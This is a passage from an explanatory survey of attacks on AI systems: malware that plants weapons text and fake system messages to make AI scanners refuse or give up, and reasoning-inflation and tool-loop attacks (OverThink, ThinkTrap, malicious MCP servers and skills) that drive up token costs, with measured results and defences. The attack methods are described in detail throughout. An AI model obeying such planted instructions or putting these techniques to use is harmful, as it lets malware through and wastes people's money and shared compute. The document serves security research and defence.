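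The scrambled JavaScript file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material that a model's safety rules forbid. According to *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), the material concerned nuclear and biological weapons. Bun skips comments, so the text did not affect how the malware ran. Socket thinks the attackers meant it to make AI scanners refuse to analyze the file, or to confuse them before they reached the code.

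StepSecurity instead read the text as an order to ignore the scrambled code and report the package as clean. Both interpretations may be correct, because the attackers changed their files often and a single comment can contain both fake instructions and forbidden subjects. Zscaler lists more than one version of the JavaScript file. Cohen examined a file from an npm package in the same series of attacks. Its text imitated classified documents about weapons and contained no instruction to report the package as clean.

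### One file, several AI systems

Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, gave that file to several AI systems. Some were ordinary chatbots, and he accessed others through a programming interface (API), as scanning software normally does. He also tried Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a copy of the open model Qwen running on a local computer.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
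| Claude, in every setup including Claude Code | Blocked |
| Gemini, through the API | Blocked |
| Gemini, chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Found the malware |
| DeepSeek | Found the malware |
| Qwen, on a local computer | Found the malware |

The systems that weren't blocked read to the end of the file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. Cohen concludes that the result depended on whether a safety classifier blocked the model, not on the model's ability to recognise malware, partly because Gemini succeeded as a chatbot and failed through the API. This is suggestive, but a company's chatbot and API can differ in other ways too.

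Cohen's other, stronger reason is that in the blocked cases he could watch the answer appear before it was cut off. The model had begun to point out the scrambled code, the suspicious command that ran it and even the planted text. Then the classifier cut off the analysis, and a refusal replaced it. The planted text had not fooled the model, so a better model would probably have made no difference.

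This test used a single file in June 2026, and Cohen expects results to change as companies adjust their classifiers. But it shows that the attack can work on systems in ordinary use, at least against scanners built on Claude or on Gemini's API.

A classifier that checks the whole file will react to the forbidden material wherever it is, so the attackers could have put it at the end instead of the beginning. Putting it first helps them if the scanner is an agent that reads a long file in parts, because the agent may stop before it has seen any code.

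### Anthropic's test string in malware

There is little evidence that malware authors have used Anthropic's string for testing refusals, though it would have been an obvious choice. Frichette lists one sighting in the wild, labelled "Vibe reversing" malware, but gives no details of the file, its author or whether the string stopped a scanner.

The string would not have helped the Hades attackers, because Anthropic had disabled it by May, before their packages appeared. Text about weapons still stopped Claude in Cohen's test in mid-June.

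### False errors and a weapons request

Other attackers have tried to stop scanners without mentioning weapons. In June 2026, researchers at SentinelLabs described macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals data from Mac computers and gives its operators remote control. They linked it to North Korea with high confidence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, the program contained 38 fake system messages about expired access, memory and disk errors, and repeated failures, written in the style of an AI analysis tool's own messages. An agent that believed them might decide that its tools had broken and give up.

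That summer, little more than a year after Skynet, groups with links to governments were using the same basic idea. UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that installed further malware and contained a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET, the security company that found the script, called the technique GuardBreaker. The comment did nothing when the script ran, and ESET concluded that the attackers expected an AI scanner to be among the target's defences. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that UAC-0099 has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence.

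The technique is still unreliable. Fetterman, writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, studied 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026 that contained text aimed at AI systems. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Most attackers would not rely on those odds alone, but adding a comment takes almost no effort.

### When no answer means "nothing found"

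Whether a refusal lets malware in depends on how the surrounding software handles it. Suppose a company's scanner prompts a model to list suspicious findings and blocks any package with at least one. A harmless package produces an empty list and goes through. If a classifier stops the model from reading a Hades package, the list is also empty, so the malware goes through.

Engineers call this failing open, or letting an item through when a check gives no answer. The mistake is easy to make with Claude because its service does not report a refusal as an error. A programmer who later finds the package in the scanner's records would trust it more than if there had been no scanner.

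The alternative is to fail closed, which means holding the item until another check clears it. Cohen recommends sending a package to other scanning tools, a test environment or a person whenever the model refuses, and Zscaler gives similar advice. Under that rule, the weapons text would delay the package and draw attention to it.

It is unclear how often scanners make this mistake in practice. Neither Socket nor Cohen names a working scanner that let a package through because of a refusal. Socket's own AI scanner flagged one of the malicious packages, but that package had shipped without the JavaScript file containing the planted text, so the result doesn't show whether the text would have stopped the scanner.

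### Signs that need no AI

The Hades attackers disguised their code but left plenty of evidence elsewhere. Cohen's npm package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe other code and don't need to run anything, yet it ran a program during installation. It also unpacked and ran a long scrambled string, and it required Bun for no good reason. A comment about weapons doesn't affect traditional tools, and Socket notes that these still worked, including searches for known patterns, measurements of a file's randomness, and rules about a program's behavior when it runs.

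The way the attackers published their packages also revealed the attack. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that six malicious versions appeared on PyPI in under a minute. The attackers uploaded all six with Bun, although Python programmers normally use Python's own tools. Endor Labs quarantined them within 30 minutes. In a related attack, someone used a stolen account to add the worm to the AI coding project gpt-pilot. The Hacker News reports that the project's automatic style checker rejected the code twice for incorrect formatting.

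The planted text can be evidence of an attack. Fetterman notes that a model can only react to text it can read, so attackers can't scramble this part of the file, and an ordinary search can find it. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model sees the code. This would have removed the Hades text but not the Skynet message, which was part of the program. A scanner that treats all text addressed to AI as hostile would raise false alarms, because many legitimate packages now contain instructions for models. Cloudflare therefore suggests comparing the text's description of a program with what the code does.

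## Making a model think for too long

The weapons text in the Hades files worked by cutting an AI scanner's response short. An attacker can also prolong a response so that the answer comes late, costs far more than it should, or never comes.

### Why longer responses cost more

A language model reads the whole prompt in a single pass, then makes another full pass for every token it writes, so writing 5,000 tokens takes about a hundred times as many passes as writing 50. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the server has to store intermediate results for every token so far in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), so a long response also takes up memory that other users' requests need.

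Reasoning models make very long responses much more likely. Before such a model answers, it writes out intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. Providers charge for these reasoning tokens but often hide them from the user. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of one request as

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

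where κ is the cost of processing one token. This is a simplification, because a token that the model writes usually costs more than one it reads. Of the three quantities, the reasoning is the easiest to inflate unnoticed. A provider can limit the length of the input, and a user will notice a very long answer, but the amount of reasoning depends on how hard the problem is for the model.

Attacks that increase a model's running time are older than reasoning models. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) traces the weakness to systems such as translation software, whose workload also depended on the input. An attacker can trigger a far wider range of work in a reasoning model.

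### What the attacker tries to maximise

Suppose a user asks an agent a question q, and the agent reads a web page z to answer it. Let R(q, z) be the number of reasoning tokens the model writes, and a(q, z) its final answer. An attacker who controls the page has this problem to solve:

choose z to maximise E[R(q, z)], subject to a(q, z) ≈ a(q, z₀)

Here z₀ is the original page. The formula uses E, the expected value or long-run average, because the same input can produce reasoning of very different lengths on different runs. The condition on the right keeps the answer about the same, so the user has no reason to look for a fault.

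That condition matters to an attacker who plants text for a stranger's agent and wants it to go unnoticed and keep costing the stranger money. But someone who sends prompts directly to a chatbot to tie up its servers doesn't care what it answers. The provider bears most of the cost of a direct attack, because many subscribers pay a flat fee however much computing their prompts use.

### OverThink: a puzzle hidden in a document

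*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a model think for longer without changing its answer. The attacker hides a puzzle, called a decoy, in a page or file that the model will read, and leaves the user's question unchanged. The model solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question as usual.

A puzzle can be easier for people and still make a model reason for longer. Sudoku puzzles took three models an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues think the best decoys have many small steps that the model can check, because every failed check sends it back to an earlier step. For most experiments they used a Markov decision process, a maths problem about actions that lead to different states and rewards. A second language model then wrote variations,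 and the researchers kept those that produced the most reasoning. An AI therefore wrote part of the attack text, but people designed the attack, and it reached the target model in an ordinary document.

A model may ignore a puzzle with no apparent purpose, or mention it in the answer. The researchers therefore gave the model a plausible reason to solve it and made sure the solution barely affected the answer. Some versions failed. In one recorded run, the model's reasoning described the puzzle as a possible attempt at manipulation, and the model went back to the user's question.

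The largest test covered nine models. The researchers inserted one general-purpose puzzle into the background text for each question. They used 100 questions each from SQuAD and FreshQA, two sets of factual questions, and 150 problems that require reasoning about a story, including murder mysteries. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens that six of the models used before and after the attack.

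| Model | SQuAD | FreshQA | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |
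| Mistral | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 800 → 3,980 (5×) |

The well-known factor of 46 is so high in large part because the SQuAD questions are easy. The puzzle added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on every kind of question, but o1 needed only 160 tokens on SQuAD without it.

The attack also increases the bill by less than it increases reasoning. Kumar and colleagues quote a price for GPT-5.5 Pro that is 4.5 times as high for output as for input. At that ratio, o1's average SQuAD question would cost about 34 times as much under attack. Its average FreshQA question would cost only about four times as much, because the model reads more than 7,000 tokens of background text with or without the puzzle.

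An attacker who knows which page the agent will read can do better. On FreshQA, a puzzle optimised and written to fit the page's subject raised GPT-5's reasoning from 560 tokens to about 15,500, 27.7 times as many. Accuracy stayed at 86%, although traces of the puzzle appeared in some answers. But the same method reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 90% to 80%, and in the larger test Claude 3.7 went from solving 80% of the murder mysteries to 66%.

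Kumar and colleagues also tested three coding agents on small programming jobs, such as writing a blackjack game, with the puzzle placed in a README, the project's code or a skill. Poisoned skills were the most effective. They multiplied reasoning tokens by 12.7 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3 in Codex running GPT-5.4 and 2.8 in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. All the finished programs still passed their tests. The researchers call Claude Code the most robust, but they compare only hidden reasoning. Claude Code's other output rose from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, because agents sometimes write extra programs to solve the puzzle. Total output, including reasoning, rose about fourfold for Claude Code and slightly less for Codex.

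### Defences against hidden puzzles

None of the three commercial or open guardrails that Kumar and colleagues tried flagged the puzzles, which contain nothing forbidden. Lowering o1's reasoning effort reduced the number of tokens each attack used, but not the proportional increase. The puzzle raised reasoning from 350 to 4,940 tokens at the low setting and from 810 to 10,180 at the high setting.

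The researchers then had another model filter irrelevant material out of the background text before the reasoning model read it. This stopped the puzzles woven into the subject, but it also removed information the reasoning model needed, and accuracy fell by about half. Against the general-purpose puzzle, filtering did not stop the extra reasoning, and accuracy fell to zero.

Paraphrasing the text worked better than the paper's summary suggests. With this defense, the model did half its normal amount of reasoning when attacked with the general-purpose puzzle and 1.5 times the normal amount with the tailored one, compared with about six times for an undefended model. Its accuracy was 50% and 40% respectively, compared with 60% without an attack. These accuracy figures are not very reliable, because the undefended model scored 100% under attack, which is hard to explain except by a small sample.

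### ThinkTrap: searching by the length of the reply

ThinkTrap, which Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, uses a search program to write its prompts, whereas Kumar and colleagues started from a type of puzzle they already knew took a lot of computation. The attacker is an ordinary user of the service who needs only to send prompts and measure the length of the replies.

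The main difficulty is that words don't come in small steps. A program can change a number slightly and see whether the result improves, but it can't make a word slightly different. ThinkTrap therefore searches over numbers and turns them into words:

1. The program picks several short lists of numbers at random.
2. It converts each list into a short string of words, using the vocabulary of a freely available model.
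3. It sends each string to the target and counts the tokens in the reply.
4. It keeps the lists that produced the longest replies, picks new lists near them and repeats.

Li and colleagues tried this on eight models available through paid or free services: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Lumimaid, Magistral, an OpenAI model listed as GPT-o4, DeepSeek R1, Microsoft's version of R1, a small Qwen3 model from DeepSeek, and Llama 3.2. They capped replies at 4,096 tokens and counted an attack as successful if the reply passed 4,000. A total search budget of 10,000 tokens, less than three full-length replies, was enough for four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The others needed up to 100,000. The search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for the OpenAI model, and always took less than an hour.

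ThinkTrap beat four older methods on seven of the eight models. On the eighth, Llama 3.2, one of the older methods produced longer replies when the budget was very small. Most prompts did not transfer to other models. For example, prompts made for a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output usually drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models and from other Llama models. They worked much better on models trained on the same R1 output, which suggests that the weakness came from that training. An attacker would therefore have to repeat the search for most new targets, but the search is cheap enough that this is a minor obstacle.

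### Does the text have to look strange?

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), a meaningless string raised the average length of Llama 2's replies from 128 tokens to 6,019, but filters can often detect such gibberish. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks* (2024) used plain-language triggers instead, but the attacker first had to add a poisoned example to the model's training data. One example was enough, and the training cost less than a dollar.

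Newer models need no such preparation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NaturalSloth* that ordinary, harmless-looking instructions to do an impractical and pointless task made a wide range of commercial and open models produce excessive output. People wrote the first examples, and AI agents expanded the collection. Liu and colleagues trained a reasoning model to write short, natural prompts that keep other models thinking. Across ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the prompts drew six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary requests. A check on the wording of prompts caught 0.2% of them.

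A problem that makes no sense can make a model think for longer than a difficult one. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) split maths problems into facts and final questions. A genetic algorithm then swapped these between problems and kept the combinations that produced long replies full of hesitation. Each sentence remained readable, but the question no longer followed from the facts. The models tended to recheck and reinterpret the problem instead of pointing this out. The search needed only about 60 queries for each target.

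The study's headline figure of 26.1 times is the ratio of DeepSeek-R1's longest reply under attack to its longest reply to a normal problem, on a set of competition maths questions. The average increase on those questions was about 25 times for DeepSeek-R1 but only about four times for Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Altered problems that the search had developed on a small Qwen model also made the four larger models write 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as normal on a set of simple arithmetic questions.

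Contradictions also work when the attacker can't change the question. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write self-contradictory documents and planted one for each question in a searchable collection. Five commercial models then used 5.3 to 24.7 times as many reasoning tokens as normal, with GPT-5.1 near the lower end. Their answers became more accurate, perhaps because the planted documents included the figure the question asked for. Telling the models to be concise reduced Qwen-Plus's token use, the highest of the five, from 24.7 to 3.3 times normal, but GPT-5.1 still used 3.4 times as many tokens as normal.

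Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison on newer models in *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*. They compared OverThink and the genetic search with their own attack, which gives the model a personality prone to doubt and repeated checking. A language model writes a different personality for each task. The factors below count all the tokens each model wrote, including its answer.

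| Model | OverThink | Genetic search | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.05× | 2.19× | 5.54× |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.96× | 1.75× | 2.54× |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.19× | 4.69× | 7.64× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.22× | 4.04× | 5.06× |

OverThink's factors are far below 46, but only partly because the models resisted it. The puzzle added nearly 10,000 reasoning tokens on DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than it had added to o1, but the factor is small because the model already wrote more than 4,000 tokens for a normal task. On Qwen 3.5 Plus, the puzzle added only about 230, so the model probably skipped it most of the time. Mou and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own attack than its rivals. Their attack is easier to notice, because Qwen's visible answers grew from an average of 374 tokens to 16,848.

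Kumar and colleagues argue that newer models are becoming more vulnerable, because Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. But Fable 5 may just reason at greater length in general, even without an attack. There is good evidence that natural-looking text still works on 2026 models, though it now typically increases reasoning to only a few times the normal amount. Larger increases come mostly from easy questions or older models.

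### How a few long requests delay everyone else

A few extra cents per question may not matter to the person who asked. The damage is greater when many people share a server, as they do with almost every commercial model.

Suppose a server can work on eight requests at once, and an ordinary request takes 10 seconds. Users send 24 requests a minute, which need 24 × 10 = 240 seconds of work and so keep four of the eight slots busy on average. An attacker then sends one request a minute that takes four minutes to finish, which fills the other four slots on average. The attacker sends one request in 25 but uses half of the server's capacity, leaving none to handle a rise in traffic.

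If the attacker sends two such requests a minute, the server needs twelve places but has only eight. Each minute, it falls behind by as much work as four places can do in that time. After ten minutes, all eight places would need five minutes to clear the backlog, so a new user waits about five minutes for a ten-second answer. Real servers don't have fixed places and usually slow every request down as they fill up, but the arithmetic is similar.

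Liu and colleagues simulated this with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response. When 10% of requests were malicious, those requests took 64.3% of the computing time, which implies that each used about sixteen times as much computing time as a legitimate one. The server completed roughly half as many legitimate requests as before.

Li and colleagues ran ThinkTrap prompts against their own servers, not the commercial services. They sent ten prompts a minute, a rate that many services allow, to a server running a small model on four consumer graphics cards. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. Memory use on the busiest card rose from less than 4 gigabytes to 8, and after about 80 prompts many requests failed or timed out. Across their tests, the number of tokens produced per second fell to as little as 1% of normal, and the wait for the first token grew up to a hundredfold.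 One attacker at this rate would hardly affect a large provider, which has far more hardware, but a company or university that runs its own model on a few cards is much more vulnerable.

Li and colleagues also tried a scheduler that gives each request a turn of about 1,000 tokens and then sends it to the back of the queue. The server kept working under attack, but legitimate requests that needed long answers took longer, and several attackers at once could still fill the queue.

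### Robots that decide too late

For a robot, a correct answer can be useless if it comes too late. Steinberg and Gal used false warnings to make robots stop. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) instead used a sign visible to the robot's camera to delay its decision.

The models in this study take pictures and text as input, and can read writing in a picture. A language model wrote candidate sentences about driving, and a genetic search combined them into signs. The most effective signs mixed several demands, such as a moral dilemma, a calculation and an instruction to explain before deciding. Much of the delay came from the mismatch between the sign and the scene. In one example, the model repeatedly returned to a child mentioned on the sign but missing from the picture.

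Han and colleagues added four signs to 3,000 photographs of roads and asked three models what a vehicle should do. Every sign slowed every model, by a factor of between 1.15 and 6.96. They then printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it about two metres from a camera on a small robotic vehicle. This slowed one model by a factor of 4.74 and the other two by a factor of about two. When placed in pictures, text from OverThink had little effect on two of the models and text from ThinkTrap had no effect on any of them, so an attacker can't simply print out a prompt designed for chatbots.

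In one case, a model took 8.2 seconds to decide with a sign of random text in view and 47.7 seconds with the attacker's sign. At 10 metres a second, a car would travel 82 metres in the shorter time and 477 metres in the longer. But the vehicle in the experiment stood still, and even 8.2 seconds is far too slow for an emergency on the road. The danger is more realistic for slower machines, or for cars that use such a model only to plan ahead while faster software handles the braking.

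Han and colleagues recommend a time limit, after which the robot ends the reasoning early or switches to a smaller model that only chooses an action. The designer must choose this fallback carefully, because if the robot stops when time runs out, the sign has the same effect as a false warning.

### What output limits can and cannot do

A limit on output tokens is the simplest protection. It caps how much the model can generate for any request, whatever the prompt contains. In the shared-server example, if the limit ended each malicious request after 30 seconds, two such requests a minute would occupy one place instead of eight, and ordinary users would notice nothing.

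A limit on each request doesn't limit the total, though. On the small ThinkTrap server, a limit of 128 tokens kept the service stable, but 256 did not, and 1,024 was little better than no limit. Ten requests a minute at 1,024 tokens each amount to about 170 tokens a second, evidently more than the server's four cards could handle. A bigger server could handle that load easily, so these thresholds are a poor guide to other systems.

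Token limits are harder to set for reasoning models, because a legitimate problem can take as many tokens as an attack. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-Thinking used an average of 3,618 tokens on unaltered competition maths problems, and 9,016 on the longest. A limit of 4,096 would have cut off at least that longest solution. A limit of 10,000 would have let it finish, but would also have let through a typical OverThink attack on o1, which uses about 7,500 tokens. When a model reaches the limit in the middle of its reasoning, the user may pay for all those tokens and get an empty reply instead of a slow answer, which may be what the attacker wanted.

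Setting a different limit for each task would help. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating how much reasoning a task needs from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text. A simple factual question would get a small allowance, and a puzzle hidden in a web page could not raise it. The estimate will sometimes be too low, because a short question can be hard and the difficulty may lie in the document. A defense could also monitor the reasoning as it happens. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) describes a system called RADAR, which uses patterns in the model's attention, its internal weighting of earlier text, to distinguish excessive rechecking from repetitive loops. The paper's tests also measure whether the model still does useful rechecking, which a fixed limit can't ensure.

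## Trapping an agent in long and costly tool use

An output limit applies to each response separately, and an agent produces many responses during a task. An attacker who keeps the agent calling tools can therefore make its total output far larger than the limit without any single response exceeding it.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

Let M be the most tokens a model may write in one response and n the number of turns an agent takes. The agent can then write up to

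output ≤ n × M

The model solves a hidden puzzle like OverThink's within one response, so a limit of 16,384 output tokens per response is also the most the attack can use. An attack that lasts ten turns can use up to 163,840 tokens, and if nothing limits the number of turns, the total is unbounded.

This counts only what the model writes. As in the README example, the model also rereads the earlier text on every turn. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the context starts at P tokens and grows by g tokens a turn, then over n turns the model reads

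input = nP + g × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 a turn. Over 5 turns, the model processes 60,000 tokens, of which 50,000 come from the starting context and 10,000 from the added text. Over 50 turns, it processes 1,725,000 tokens, with 500,000 from the starting context and 1,225,000 from the added text. Ten times as many turns therefore require almost 29 times as much processing. The added text's share of the total rises from a sixth to 71%.

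An attacker who controls a tool also controls the size of its results. If each result is 5,000 tokens, the 50-turn total rises to 6,625,000 tokens. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to exploit this: leaving junk in the context, returning oversized tool results, and returning errors that make the agent try again. The first two mainly increase the number of tokens added per turn (g), and the third increases the number of turns (n).

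### Early attacks made the task fail

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, described what they believed was the first attack designed to make agents malfunction. They took the idea from denial-of-service attacks on websites. Agents at the time fairly often got stuck repeating a command until they reached their maximum number of steps. The attack made this more likely by adding an instruction to keep repeating the last action.

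In most of the tests, a second language model simulated the agent's tools. There were 144 test cases, covering tools for many kinds of work. In the final version of the paper, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report that the instruction raised the share of failed tasks for agents running on three models that are now old: from 15.3% to 59.4% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% on GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% on Claude 2.

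Those figures come from instructions placed in the user's own request, which an outsider usually can't edit. The researchers also built a Gmail agent and an agent that analysed data files. When the looping instruction was in the user's request, it made the Gmail agent fail 90% of the time and the data agent 85%. It worked 20% of the time when placed in an incoming email and never when placed in a data file. The headline figures therefore greatly overstate the danger to someone else's agent.

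However, the attack was hard for a model to recognise. When asked whether injected text was harmful or broke its policies, the model flagged every instruction to steal data but none of the instructions to loop. The user would still notice that the task had failed. Later attacks avoid this by letting the agent finish the task.

### A tool that withholds the answer

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack in a tool server, the program an agent contacts through MCP when it needs a particular function. The attacker changes only the server's descriptions and messages. The tool keeps its name and eventually returns the right result.

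1. The user asks a question, and the agent decides to call the tool. The attacker has no part in this decision.
2. Instead of the result, the server returns a message that the job is in progress and that the next call must include a long piece of filler text.
3. If the agent shortens the filler, the server returns an error, and the agent has to repeat the step.
4. After a set number of complete calls, the server returns the correct result, and the agent uses it to answer the user.

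The model has to write the filler into each tool call, so nearly all the extra tokens are in messages to the tool, which the user may never read.

The researchers used a search program to find messages that agents would obey. A person wrote the first version, and a language model made small edits. The program tested the edited versions on the target model and explored the most promising ones further. It looked first for wording that kept the agent calling the tool, then for wording that made each call long. Another model, GPT-4o, adapted the result to each tool. Language models therefore wrote much of the payload, but people designed the attack and a tool server delivered it.

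Formally, the attacker chooses the server's text θ to

maximise E[C(τ)], subject to Pr[the task succeeds] ≥ p_min

Here τ is the sequence of tool calls and results that follows a user's question, C(τ) is the number of tokens the model writes during it, and p_min is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. This minimum rules out the crude loops of 2024.

The tests used six models and 464 questions from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each question needed a single tool. The table gives the BFCL results.

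| Model | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Factor | Success, normal | Success, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436× | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395× | 100% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174× | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed 32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95× | 98.0% | 92.4% |
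| Qwen3 32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88× | 98.5% | 82.7% |

On ToolBench, the factors ranged from 66 to 483. The paper describes the factor of 658 as an increase in cost per query, but it is a ratio of output tokens and excludes input tokens.

As with OverThink, the highest factor came from a short normal run. Mistral Large had the highest factor because it normally needed only 87 tokens, even though it wrote the fewest of the six models under attack. The attack produced between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens on every model. If it added that many to a job that normally takes 10,000 output tokens, the factor would be between about 7 and 10.

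Success was also measured more strictly under attack than in normal runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent both wrote the long filler and answered correctly. This rule may account for some of Llama-DeepSeek's drop from 95.4% to 76.3%.

The attack also used a lot of energy and memory. Llama's energy use on ToolBench rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours, a factor of 561. The models' stored intermediate results normally filled less than 1% of the graphics memory set aside for them, but peaked at 35% to 74% under attack. A harmless job on the same machine ran at about half its usual speed on average, and in the worst case fell from 5,093 to 1,738 tokens a second. However, the researchers kept 25 queries running at once on eight powerful graphics processors, and one trapped agent would have a much smaller effect on a machine of that size.

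Zhou and colleagues ran all of these tests in a simulator. They adapted an existing agent framework, replaced real tool results with fixed placeholders, and tested only simple tasks. They warn that results could differ in working products, where an agent may have other tools and much longer jobs.

The attacker must also control a tool that the victim's agent uses. *From Shield to Target*, the study in which one document saturated a shared safety checker, considers this much harder than planting text in something the agent will fetch. But anyone can publish a tool and wait for people to install it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, cite a count of more than 16,000 public MCP servers by August 2025, most built by community developers. They found that the sites hosting these servers had no robust system for checking them.

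### The same attack in a working agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people extend with skills. The malicious skill contains written instructions and a small program. The program withholds an ordinary result, such as news headlines, until the agent has completed several steps with long filler. According to the instructions, the data provider requires these steps as a security check. Many real services require similar checks, so the agent has little reason to refuse.

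Unlike the simulator, this was a complete OpenClaw installation, with its usual standing instructions, other skills and command-line access. It ran on three commercial models. *Persistent Billable State* reports that an earlier version of the paper found six to seven times the normal token use. The latest version gives the median number of input tokens at each of three attack strengths.

| Model | Normal request | Weakest attack | Middle attack | Strongest attack | Cost, normal → strongest |
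|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 (4.3×) | 91,556 (6.9×) | 218,697 (16.4×) | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 149,523 (2.8×) | 147,991 (2.7×) | 154,844 (2.9×) | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 256,792 (4.2×) | 229,354 (3.8×) | 310,394 (5.1×) | $0.19 → $1.01 |

The factors are far lower than in the simulator, partly because the agents had a command line and could write short scripts to produce the predictable filler. Gemini wrote some of the filler itself before switching to a script, so it never wrote more than 1,273 tokens in total. DeepSeek used scripts from early on. A script can produce long filler as easily as short filler, which is probably why the stronger attacks had hardly any more effect on DeepSeek than the weakest.

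The attack remained costly even when the agent used scripts, because most of the cost came from reading. Each extra tool call sent the model the growing history again, along with OpenClaw's standing instructions and the text of every installed skill. Dong and colleagues also tried a version that changed one detail at each step, so the agent couldn't reuse its earlier filler. DeepSeek updated its script to match each new detail, but it still had to go through all the steps.

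Claude spent many of its tokens on trial and error. Under the strongest attack, its context filled up, OpenClaw replaced the history with a shorter version, and the run ended without the right answer. The user would have paid about five times the normal price. The token count for that run is partly an estimate, because Dong and colleagues added the maximum context size to the tokens used after OpenClaw shortened the history.

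The prices in the table are upper bounds because they assume the provider charges full price for all input, but most of the input was text the provider had already processed and stored. If stored text cost a tenth of the full price, the strongest attack would multiply Claude's input cost by 3.1 instead of 5.1 and DeepSeek's by 2.2 instead of 2.9. Gemini's factor would stay at about 16, because its new and stored input grew in the same proportion.

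The factor of 16.4 also depends on the choice of normal request. When Dong and colleagues compared one Gemini run under the strongest attack with a matching run without it, the attacked run used only 8.9 times as many tokens.

A malicious skill can make an agent much more expensive to run while usually still letting it finish its task. In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite 50 real skills for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, adding unnecessary checks and reports as if they were standard procedure. The cost of one very simple task on Codex rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Agents under attack still completed 80% to 92% of their tasks, about as many as usual. The more advanced model in each pair wasted fewer tokens. Token use rose by an average factor of 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 10.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages overstate the effect of a typical rewrite, because Zheng and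 Chen tried about twenty rewrites for each task and kept the most expensive result.

### What the factors measure

The published factors range from about 3 to more than 14,000, but they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Output tokens | The same question with an honest tool | 66 to 658 |
| *Clawdrain* | Input tokens | A comparable ordinary request | 2.7 to 16.4 |
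| *SkillBloat* | Input and output tokens | The same task with the original skill | 5.4 to 10.1 on average, 75.9 at most |
| *Persistent Billable State* | Input tokens | The first model call in the same session | Up to 14,293 |

The first two studies are the most comparable, because Dong and colleagues also report output tokens. Their attack multiplied output tokens by 2.1 to 15.6, compared with 66 to 658 in the simulator. The agents' scripts account for part of this gap, but the models, tasks and attack strengths also differed.

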